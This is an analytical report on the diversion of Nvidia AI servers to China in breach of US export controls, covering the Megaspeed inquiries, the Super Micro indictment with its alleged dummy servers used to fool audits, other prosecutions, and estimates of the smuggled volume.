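Investigators can test a declared end use by comparing the number of servers ordered with the power, cooling and rack space at the stated data centre. If the site is too small, some of the servers may be elsewhere, though they may also be in storage or awaiting installation. The location of servers is at issue in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

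### What Singapore and Malaysia have found

Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs published an account on 12 November 2026, which The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports in detail. The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore.

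In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, police concluded that there was too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over these possible false declarations. But they believed she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore.

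That decision applied only to her. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Most of the evidence they need is abroad. The ministry complained that Super Micro, one of the suppliers, had cooperated only to a limited extent, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little.

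Malaysian officials gave several accounts in one week of November 2026. On the 10th the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there was no investigation into Speedmatrix because nobody had given his ministry evidence of an offence. Three days later the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips imported by Speedmatrix had since left the country. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, then said police had been looking at chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, but did not say whether Speedmatrix or Megaspeed was under investigation. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had been no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

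The customs check may be difficult for the older shipments, because Malaysia's permit rule began in July 2025, after the 200 or more shipments in the trade records had arrived. Any that left again before then would have no permit application, only customs declarations that might describe the goods as something else.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by the EAR. BIS considered them a significant risk for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The listing does not establish that any server went to China.

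Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, claims that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia processors, because BIS left out a designation that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods, and most of these processors come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware, which reports his claim, disagrees because the worldwide rule on advanced chips made abroad still applies and BIS will now refuse licence applications for Megaspeed by default. McGuire's objection therefore seems to matter mainly for less powerful chips.

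### Chinese customers who rent from abroad

A Chinese company can use a server in Johor without moving it. It pays a cloud company by the hour, sends its data over the internet and receives the results. The EAR mainly control the movement of goods, software and technology, so remote rental was largely lawful until a new limit took effect on 19 November 2026. Exceptions included cases where a supplier knew that the servers would train AI models for Chinese military intelligence. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes the new limit.

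People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* (2026). Malaysia does not require data centres to name their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, so it expected them to have Chinese customers.

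The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If so, those chips were in Malaysia, as declared. YTL calls suggestions that its data centres helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and says it only provides space, power, cooling and network connections.

An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions, also financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as collateral. BIS put Apex on the Entity List with Megaspeed. A large customer might reasonably lend money to secure computing power it wants to rent, but a hidden buyer might also use a loan to pay for servers it could not buy in its own name. The loan agreement and the rental contract would help to distinguish the two cases, especially any clause about who could decide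 to move the machines.

Payments from China are to be expected under both explanations, but other evidence could help to tell them apart.

| Evidence | If servers went to China | If Chinese customers rented them in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from China | Expected | Expected |
| Chinese customers in the company's records | Possible | Expected |
| Servers at the declared sites | Some missing | All present or accounted for |
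| Electricity use | Lower than the purchases suggest | In line with the number of running servers |
| Malaysian customs records | Departures, perhaps under a false description | No departures |

A company could also do both, renting out most of its servers and sending some to China. Proof that Alibaba used machines in Johor would not account for equipment delivered elsewhere.

A harder case falls between these two. Before November 2026, a supplier needed a licence to sell advanced servers to Alibaba's own subsidiary in Malaysia, but generally did not need one to sell them to Speedmatrix, even if Speedmatrix then rented all of them to Alibaba. If Alibaba paid for the servers and controlled them from the start, a prosecutor might argue that Alibaba was the real buyer and Speedmatrix a front company. Speedmatrix could answer that it owned and operated the servers, and that Alibaba was its customer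 even if it rented all of them.

The inventory by Megaspeed's law firm could settle part of the dispute if the lawyers read serial numbers from running machines at every site and compare them with the suppliers' sales records. A count alone would be less useful because it would not show whether the servers were the ones Megaspeed bought.

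## The Super Micro case: false records, audits and a staged inspection

Federal prosecutors in New York allege that people connected with Super Micro arranged the sale of AI servers to a Southeast Asian company, which sent them on to China. When auditors came to count the servers, the group allegedly showed them warehouses stocked with replicas. Unlike in the Georgia case, where the false story was meant to convince the manufacturer, two of the three defendants worked for the manufacturer and would have had to convince their own colleagues in the compliance department.

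The case is *United States v. Liaw* (26 Cr. 100), in the Southern District of New York. The court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, two days after its filing, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. It names three men:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member.
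- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors call him a general manager, while Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls him a sales manager.
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker who worked with the company as a contractor. Prosecutors call him a "fixer".

Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. No jury has heard the evidence, so the allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproved.

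### From the United States to Taiwan and on to China

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. According to prosecutors, Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

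Until the last step, this would have looked like the ordinary business of a manufacturer moving goods to its own site in Taiwan and then delivering them to a customer. Only the first leg, out of the United States, required a US export filing.

The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever had a licence to send them to China. Prosecutors have not publicly identified Company-1 or its Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

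### What the $2.5 billion measures

Company-1's purchases from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion. Headlines often report that total as the value of the servers smuggled. Prosecutors give a value for the servers that went to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when the group allegedly diverted at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States.

The $510 million is about a fifth of the total. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" of servers went to China over the whole scheme, but they have not said how much of the other $2 billion worth went there. They may have the best shipping records for those few weeks, or may have picked the busiest period as an example. A jury could convict the defendants of conspiracy without deciding how many servers reached China.

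eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the period as three weeks, which fits the dates better than the six weeks given in The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. Over three weeks, $510 million comes to about $24 million a day. At the price on the Thai purchase order in the Georgia case, it would have bought about 1,900 servers, but servers with B200 chips cost more, so the true number was probably lower. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* spoke of "hundreds of servers".

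Company-1's orders grew quickly. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that it was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in the fiscal year ending June 2024, accounting for $99.7 million in revenue. Company-1 must therefore have bought about $2.4 billion of servers in the next 18 months.

In January 2025, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", and a few days later wrote that "all your 512 x B200" could ship by February. Gerut takes the 512 to be chips, which would fill 64 servers. May 13 was the expected start of the AI Diffusion Rule, after which sales to much of Southeast Asia would have needed a licence, so many honest sellers had the same reason to hurry. The messages help the prosecution only if other evidence shows that Liaw knew the servers would go to China. But the $510 million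 of diversions took place in the last weeks before the deadline or very soon after it.

### How the orders passed internal review

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, NonPro Archive reports. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds removed. The public accounts do not describe what the two said to the compliance staff or who released the shipments. Those details could matter at trial, because asking when a hold will end is quite different from giving a false reason to end it.

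The defendants, some of whom worked at Super Micro, and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records and sent false messages naming Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors say they did this to get Super Micro's internal approval for the servers.

Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for its purchases. If the leases stated a large enough figure, a capacity check based on them would have found no shortfall. A reviewer who wanted to confirm a lease with the landlord might have relied on Chang for the landlord's phone number.

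For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor employed by Super Micro and worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see. An outsider rarely has a say in which employee a manufacturer sends, and an insider may also know which documents the compliance team will ask for and what would make it suspicious.

In the Georgia case, the seller's employee noticed that nobody from the Thai company was on an email, and Nvidia then did its own search for the end user, so neither relied entirely on people on the buyer's side. At Super Micro, a compliance officer with doubts about Company-1 would naturally have asked the colleagues who managed the account. If the prosecution is right, two of those colleagues were part of the scheme, and their answers would have made the false documents more convincing.

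### A review that sampled eleven transactions

At about the same time, while the alleged scheme was under way, a separate inquiry at Super Micro examined exports. The company's auditor, EY, had resigned in October 2024, and a board member, Susie Giordano, led an investigation into the reasons. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Giordano reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion.

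It is not clear how she chose the 11 transactions or whether any involved Company-1. If, for example, one in every 20 sales of restricted servers went to Company-1 and she chose at random, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. A larger sample would have lowered that chance, but it would have helped little if the reviewers judged each sale by its paperwork, because the file for a Company-1 order allegedly contained an end-user record and a lease created to convince anyone who read them.

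### The count of August 2025

Super Micro planned a second, more rigorous audit of Company-1 for August 2025. The real servers had already gone to China, so Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for the audit by filling Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, which prosecutors define as non-working physical replicas of Super Micro's machines.

Sun allegedly wrote that the preparations would need about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Any of those workers could have told somebody about the replicas. The Justice Department has not said whether any of them did, or how investigators obtained the defendants' encrypted messages.

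During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly off site, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and continued placing orders within days, according to prosecutors.

Sources disagree about how many of the 2,107 units were fake. The Justice Department refers to thousands of dummies, Gerut to hundreds. If the lower figure is right, the count must have included something else, such as real servers that had not yet left or boxes that nobody opened. Prosecutors published photographs of some of the dummies at one warehouse but have not explained how the auditors reached their total.

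Even a correct count might have left much of the equipment unaccounted for. If 2,107 servers made up the full $2.5 billion of purchases, each would have cost about $1.19 million, more than four times the price on the Thai purchase order. Company-1 placed some of its orders after August, and newer servers cost more, so the gap at the time was smaller than this suggests. An auditor could have measured the gap by comparing the count with the number of servers Super Micro had delivered by then.

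The location also raised questions, because Company-1's leases were supposed to show that it had data-centre space, yet the auditors went to warehouses. Running 2,107 servers would take roughly 21 to 30 megawatts, depending on the model, and a customer whose building is late may have to store them. But because servers lose value quickly as newer chips appear, a customer with more than 2,000 in storage has little reason to order more a few days later unless it expects to have room for all of them soon.

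### The inspection of December 2025

In December 2025, a BIS officer visited Company-1 for a post-shipment verification. Some of the dummies from August were allegedly at a warehouse that Company-1 rented.

Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker unpacked the dummies. They allegedly used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in Super Micro packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed the work, and the Justice Department released still images that it says show the two men.

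The Justice Department does not say that the stickers came off the real servers, though journalists often report that they did. If those servers had left months earlier, the stickers on hand in December may have come from somewhere else. The men might have needed different serial numbers than in August, because the BIS officer could have come to check different shipments.

Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" and said he worked for Company-1's law firm. He then answered questions about the servers that were supposed to be in storage. The Indian Express reports that, according to the indictment, he made false statements to the officer during the visit.

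Prosecutors describe the staging as an "attempt" to pass the inspection and do not say whether it worked. Investigators had the footage by the time of the indictment, about three months later, but the Justice Department has not said who owned the cameras or when agents first saw the recording. Agents may have already suspected Company-1 and used the visit to see how it would respond, or the replicas may have fooled the officer until the footage or other evidence emerged. The August audit is therefore the clearer example of a check that failed.

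The Next Web argues that export controls work largely on trust, because they depend on the buyer's declaration and on compliance teams that someone with a hair dryer and a rented warehouse can fool. That is a fair criticism of checks that rely on labels, but an inspection can be useful even when the inspector sees nothing wrong. Sun had to handle the replicas on camera and lie to a federal officer to pass this one, and both acts gave prosecutors evidence that he knew the real servers were elsewhere.

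### What an inspector learns by switching a server on

An inspector who counts boxes and reads their labels learns only how many labelled boxes are in the building that day. Matching the serial numbers to the manufacturer's sales records rules out careless mistakes, but anyone who can print or move a sticker can fake a match. The table compares these checks with more demanding ones.

| Check | What a good result shows | Would it expose a non-working replica? |
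|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | The expected number of boxes is there | No |
| Compare stickers with sales records | The labels carry the right serial numbers | No, if somebody has attached matching labels |
| Open the case | The parts look right | Perhaps, depending on the replica and the inspector's knowledge |
| Switch the machine on | It is a working computer | Yes |
| Read the serial numbers stored in the chips | These are the chips that the manufacturer sold | Yes, and it would also expose a working server borrowed from someone else |

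A non-working replica cannot start up or report a stored serial number. No public account mentions anyone trying to switch on a machine in August or December. Doing so may have been awkward in the warehouses, because a storage building may lack suitable power sockets or cooling.

An inspector would not need to test every machine to detect dummies. If all 2,107 units had been dummies, the first test would have failed. If only one in ten had been, testing 29 units chosen at random would have had about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of finding at least one. But the inspector has to choose the units and watch them until they are tested. Otherwise the people running the warehouse could present a few working servers for testing.

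One machine that fails to start proves little, since new servers sometimes have faults or arrive with parts missing. Several failures in a row would be much harder to explain. A successful test shows only where a server was that day, and the owner could move it the next morning. The owner also controls the computer that displays the stored serial number, so an inspector would do better to run the query with software brought from outside.

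Company-1 had time to prepare for both visits. A surprise visit would have left less time to move stickers, but a foreign government may not allow US officers to arrive unannounced, and a manufacturer can insist on surprise audits only if its contract with the customer allows them.

### Sun's guilty plea

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, and a court filing made the plea public the next day. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). News reports do not include the date he signed the agreement, which may have been before the hearing.

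The March indictment charged each man with three counts of conspiracy, one each for violating the Export Control Reform Act, smuggling goods and defrauding the United States. Sun pleaded guilty to those three counts and a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. Nobody has publicly explained the added count, but conduct like the staged inspection could support it.

Sun's guilty plea establishes his own guilt on those counts, but it does not prove every statement in the indictment. It is unclear from the reports which facts he admitted in court. A jury also cannot treat his plea as proof that Liaw is guilty. But if Sun testifies, he could explain the messages about the audit and describe what Liaw knew.

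Tom's Hardware notes that the details of any cooperation agreement have not been disclosed. The court has set his sentencing for 8 September 2027, eleven months after the plea. Courts often sentence a cooperating defendant after the other defendants' trial, so that the judge can consider the cooperator's testimony. The date would fit such an arrangement, but a complicated case can also delay sentencing for other reasons.

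### Liaw's defence and Chang's absence

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and the court released him on a $5 million bond. The export conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two charges carry up to five years each.

Reports also conflict on his trial date. In October, Tom's Hardware still gave the date as 2 November 2026, but Gerut had reported in August that the court had moved the trial to March 2027. She attributed the delay to a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro for documents about the defendants. Liaw's lawyer disclosed the subpoena at a hearing in June and argued that the company's response could include material useful to the defence. March 2027 is the better-supported date. In mid-November 2026, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer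 as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court.

The main question for the jury will probably be what Liaw knew. Some of the published messages could be innocent. A sales executive might call an audit result "spectacular" because a large customer had passed and could order again. In March 2025, a Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. An honest seller might also reassure a nervous customer, but a customer using the servers itself would have had little reason to be nervous.

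In August 2025, one of the brokers sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests for chip smuggling. He allegedly replied with sobbing-face emojis. Prosecutors can argue that the reply shows he recognized his own conduct in the announcement, though his lawyers can argue that it could equally have expressed sympathy or worry about the industry.

Other messages could be more damaging. Prosecutors say the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives discussed where in China to send the servers and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team. The Justice Department's announcement does not say which defendant wrote which messages. If Liaw discussed delivery addresses in China, he would struggle to claim that he believed Company-1 was the end user. If only Sun and the brokers did, Liaw's lawyers could argue that Sun had deceived him too.

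Chang has not appeared in court. Several of the allegations about internal review depend on what he did, including those about the false leases and the choice of the friendly auditor. Prosecutors can still use documents and witnesses to present those events at Liaw's trial, but the court will not hear Chang's explanation unless he is caught or returns.

### Super Micro's account and its board's review

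Super Micro is not a defendant. Its co-founder and chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the company appeared to be the victim of schemes that had deceived federal authorities and its own compliance team. The prosecution's account partly supports him, since it also describes the compliance team as a target of the deception.

Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work if they act at least partly for its benefit, even when they break its rules. Super Micro made about $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1. Prosecutors can choose whether to charge a company in that position, and may consider how well its compliance programme worked and how much it cooperated.

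The board's independent directors began an investigation after the indictment. Scott Angel, a former Deloitte audit partner, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee, led it with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. In August 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigators had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme.

The finding about current managers does not cover Liaw, who had left the company by then. The company also stated that the investigation did not find it had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". A sale to Company-1 would not be a direct sale to China, even if every server ended up there. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and those of a selection of other customers, but the company did not say how many customers were selected or publish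 the full report.

The directors did find problems among lower-ranking employees. Super Micro disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and dismissed some of them. It did not say whether any of the disciplined employees had worked on Company-1's orders. The board adopted all the investigators' recommendations for improving export compliance. The company said it had already made its acting chief compliance officer report to the general counsel in April. That could help protect her decisions from pressure from the sales department, which earns nothing while a shipment is on hold.

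Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Gerut that the company had "basically said, 'nothing to see here'". Other inquiries continue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has subpoenaed documents about Super Micro's customers, including Company-1. In July 2026, authorities in Taiwan detained four Super Micro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company. Law360's *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (2026) reports that in October a shareholder sued directors and officers, accusing them of enabling the alleged scheme. Singapore's government has complained of limited cooperation, but Mint reports that Super Micro says it has been responsive there and has cooperated fully with American and Taiwanese officials.

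In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran by a similar route. A distributor in Dubai had passed the company's products on to Iran between 2001 and 2003. Super Micro paid about $455,000 in a criminal fine and two civil settlements. By 2025, the company had therefore known for almost two decades that a distributor in a permitted country could be supplying a customer in a forbidden one. Prosecutors did not charge any of the founders in the Iran case, and it is not evidence of what Liaw knew in 2025.

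## How much is diverted this way, and what has been proved

The dollar figures in the other cases, like the two in the Super Micro case, measure different things, so adding them up would produce a meaningless total. Dennis (2026) notes in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that the Tampa figure is money the group received, while the figures for three larger cases are the value of the hardware.

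| Case | Alleged value | Servers or chips | Period | Transit or declared countries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa (Janford) | $3.89 million in payments from China | 400 A100 chips sent; agents stopped ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips | September 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged |
| Houston (Hao Global) | $160 million in actual and attempted exports | 7,032 chips in the purchase agreements | October 2024 to May 2025 | Singapore, Malaysia; Canada for relabelled goods | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
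| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | Tens of millions of dollars in exports | More than 200 H100 chips, plus graphics cards | October 2022 to July 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Two people charged |
| Georgia | About $170 million for the first order | 750 servers, then a request for 500; no deliveries | 2023 to 2024 | Thailand | Three people charged by complaint |
| Los Angeles (Earthmade) | More than $300 million in exports | 27 servers in one documented order | 2023 to 2024 | Malaysia, Singapore | Lui charged |
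| New York (Super Micro) | $2.5 billion in sales, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China | "Hundreds of servers", according to an FBI official | 2024 to 2025 | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
| Singapore (Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life) | More than US$390 million, an early figure for the alleged fraud | 917 servers that Aperia sold on | November 2023 to February 2025 | Malaysia | Five people and six companies charged |
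| Keelung | – | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | – | – | Eight or nine people indicted |

The guilty pleas are the firmest evidence in the table. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses the figure in Hsu's plea agreement of 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. That is a quarter of the number Hao Global agreed to buy.

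Reports of Sun's plea give no number of servers. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. It dates the agreement to 12 November, about a month after other outlets reported the plea. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, so a jury is unlikely to consider the $510 million allegation before then.

Sources disagree on how many H100 chips ALX bought from Super Micro. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported more than 200, but Epoch lists about 1,600, the number that 200 eight-chip servers would hold. At the price on the Thai purchase order in the Georgia case, 200 chips would cost about $7 million and 1,600 about $53 million. The larger number better fits the Justice Department's figure of "tens of millions of dollars" in the ALX case, though that case also covers graphics cards.

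### Estimates based on sellers in China

Large-scale smuggling probably began after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a House committee that he knew of no public evidence of it before then. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed participants in eight networks, each of which provided evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

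In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. The range appears in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), an announcement by their think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Epoch gives their central estimate as 140,000.

CNAS (2025) drew part of its evidence from three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average, and listings for separate cards about 400. These figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the paper calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers could have advertised the same servers, or a seller could have listed chips it did not have.

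Their model multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. According to Epoch's description of the inputs, there were probably 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, multiply to about 118,000 chips. The low values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the high values give 1.8 million, so a modest error in either input changes the estimate considerably.

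### The 2026 estimates

Epoch's report, published in April 2026, estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 on 8-bit numbers. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as more than two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure.

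Epoch combined two methods. The first starts with a list of alleged diversions totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly 90% of the total comes from one case still awaiting trial and one company that no government has charged.

The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap that Bloomberg reported. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the other 50,000 may have been in storage or elsewhere, so Epoch assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went to China. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went there.

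Epoch then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected. A rough version of its calculation counts three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of Megaspeed's and all of the remaining 30,000 or so, which makes about 191,000. If 80% of that is accurate, 153,000 remain. The final answer depends on how much smuggling the public cases capture:

- If they capture 80%, the total is about 191,000.
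- If they capture 25%, it is about 612,000.
- If they capture 10%, it is about 1.5 million.

Epoch's own simulation of this method gives a central estimate of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The simulation uses a central detection rate of 25%, based on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those comparisons are weak, but nobody has directly measured the rate for chip smuggling.

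The second method updates the CNAS model for 2025. It allows for larger sellers between April and July, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China in those months. Epoch uses prices to convert that sum into about 24,000 chips, then adds this figure to the evidence on how much a seller could handle. The method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

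Averaging the two methods narrows the range, but this is justified only if their errors are largely unrelated. The evidence for both includes the same five smugglers or dealers and some of the same press investigations, so their similar results are only limited confirmation. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 alone, compared with Epoch's 480,000 for that year, but he started from the CNAS estimate. Epoch's figure is higher mainly because Epoch assumed more of the chips were Blackwells.

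Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a trade-data analysis from September 2026, depends less on the press reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Selling these chips is legal within China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia. But two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, including how they value goods and record a shipment's country of origin. The analysis also covers only one route and doesn't show how many of the servers contained controlled chips.

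US officials have given the press a figure but have not published the evidence for it. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of data centres under construction in western China with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Officials now think smugglers have already brought in at least that many. Construction plans show what operators hoped to buy, so officials would need other information to know what had arrived.

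### How much goes through reseller chains

Epoch assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers and brokers in China's grey market, with a 90% range of 57% to 96%. It bases this on its judgement of the share of sales that journalists could have discovered. The figure concerns the last sale in China and does not measure how many servers left their manufacturer through several resellers or with a false end-use statement.

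Epoch notes that all the known diversions went through middlemen. But in the largest case, Super Micro allegedly sold directly to Company-1. Most of the alleged volume therefore involved a false end user, but the share that passed through a long chain of resellers is unknown. The estimates also exclude servers that Chinese customers rent abroad, because those servers stay outside China.

### Nvidia's argument about support

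Nvidia once claimed there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). After Lui's arrest, the company instead called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", as NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports. The technical argument is that Nvidia refuses to support or repair restricted products.

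Losing support raises the buyer's costs, but perhaps not by enough to deter the purchase. Suppose a buyer has 1,900 servers, roughly what $510 million would buy at the Thai order's price. If 5% of the working servers fail each year and none can be repaired, about 1,630 still work after three years (1,900 × 0.95³). The buyer could keep more of them working by using parts from broken servers for repairs.

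Chinese buyers seem to have accepted these drawbacks. Epoch reports that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one set of deals, a dealer named Leslie Zhou allegedly sold about $50 million of equipment for $103 million. Customers would probably not keep paying such premiums if they expected the machines to be useless. The quantities alleged in the Super Micro and Earthmade cases also suggest that lack of support does not keep smuggling small.

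The court cases do not show how well the servers worked after reaching China. Nvidia may be right that smuggled clusters break down more often or train models more slowly. It also told Bloomberg that Chinese companies do not need to smuggle its hardware because Huawei's AI chips have improved. Huawei's progress could reduce future demand for smuggled servers, but the high resale prices suggest that many buyers did not consider domestic chips an adequate substitute in 2024 and 2025.

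Hiding a large order may be harder than running the servers without support. Epoch cites a report about a broker called William, whose $120 million order was big enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment had been installed properly.

### Which schemes reach court

Prosecutors can charge only the schemes they discover. Informants helped expose the Georgia, Houston and Singapore cases, so a scheme is more likely to stay hidden if none of its members or workers talk. Schemes with careless paperwork are probably also over-represented among the charged cases.

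Large schemes may also be easier to find, so scaling up from known schemes can overstate the total. Suppose one network smuggles 10,000 chips and nine others smuggle 500 each. If investigators catch only the largest, they have found 10% of the networks but 69% of the chips. Multiplying the known quantity by ten, because one network in ten was caught, would give a total nearly seven times too high.

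Six of the eight cases in the table are American, and all six involve hardware or a seller in the United States. US agents can question the seller, search its warehouse and compare the sale with export filings. They can gather much less evidence when a factory in Taiwan ships servers directly to Malaysia. The $510 million in the Super Micro case covers only servers assembled in the United States, so it may leave out foreign-made machines.

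Some schemes that investigators discover do not lead to charges. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites unnamed officials who claim that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others obstructed investigations into suspicious exports. One source said there had been 50 or 60 investigations before the department cut them back. Some investigators reportedly took their leads to the FBI instead. A spokesman for Lutnick called allegations that he interfered "completely false".

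The US government says it has charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. More charges may follow. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reports that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness and have asked it for information about the Super Micro and Megaspeed investigations.

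### Excluded evidence and proof from abroad

EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five US prosecutions, but does not name the case, describe the evidence or give the judge's reason. Readers therefore can't use the ruling to assess the strength of any particular case.

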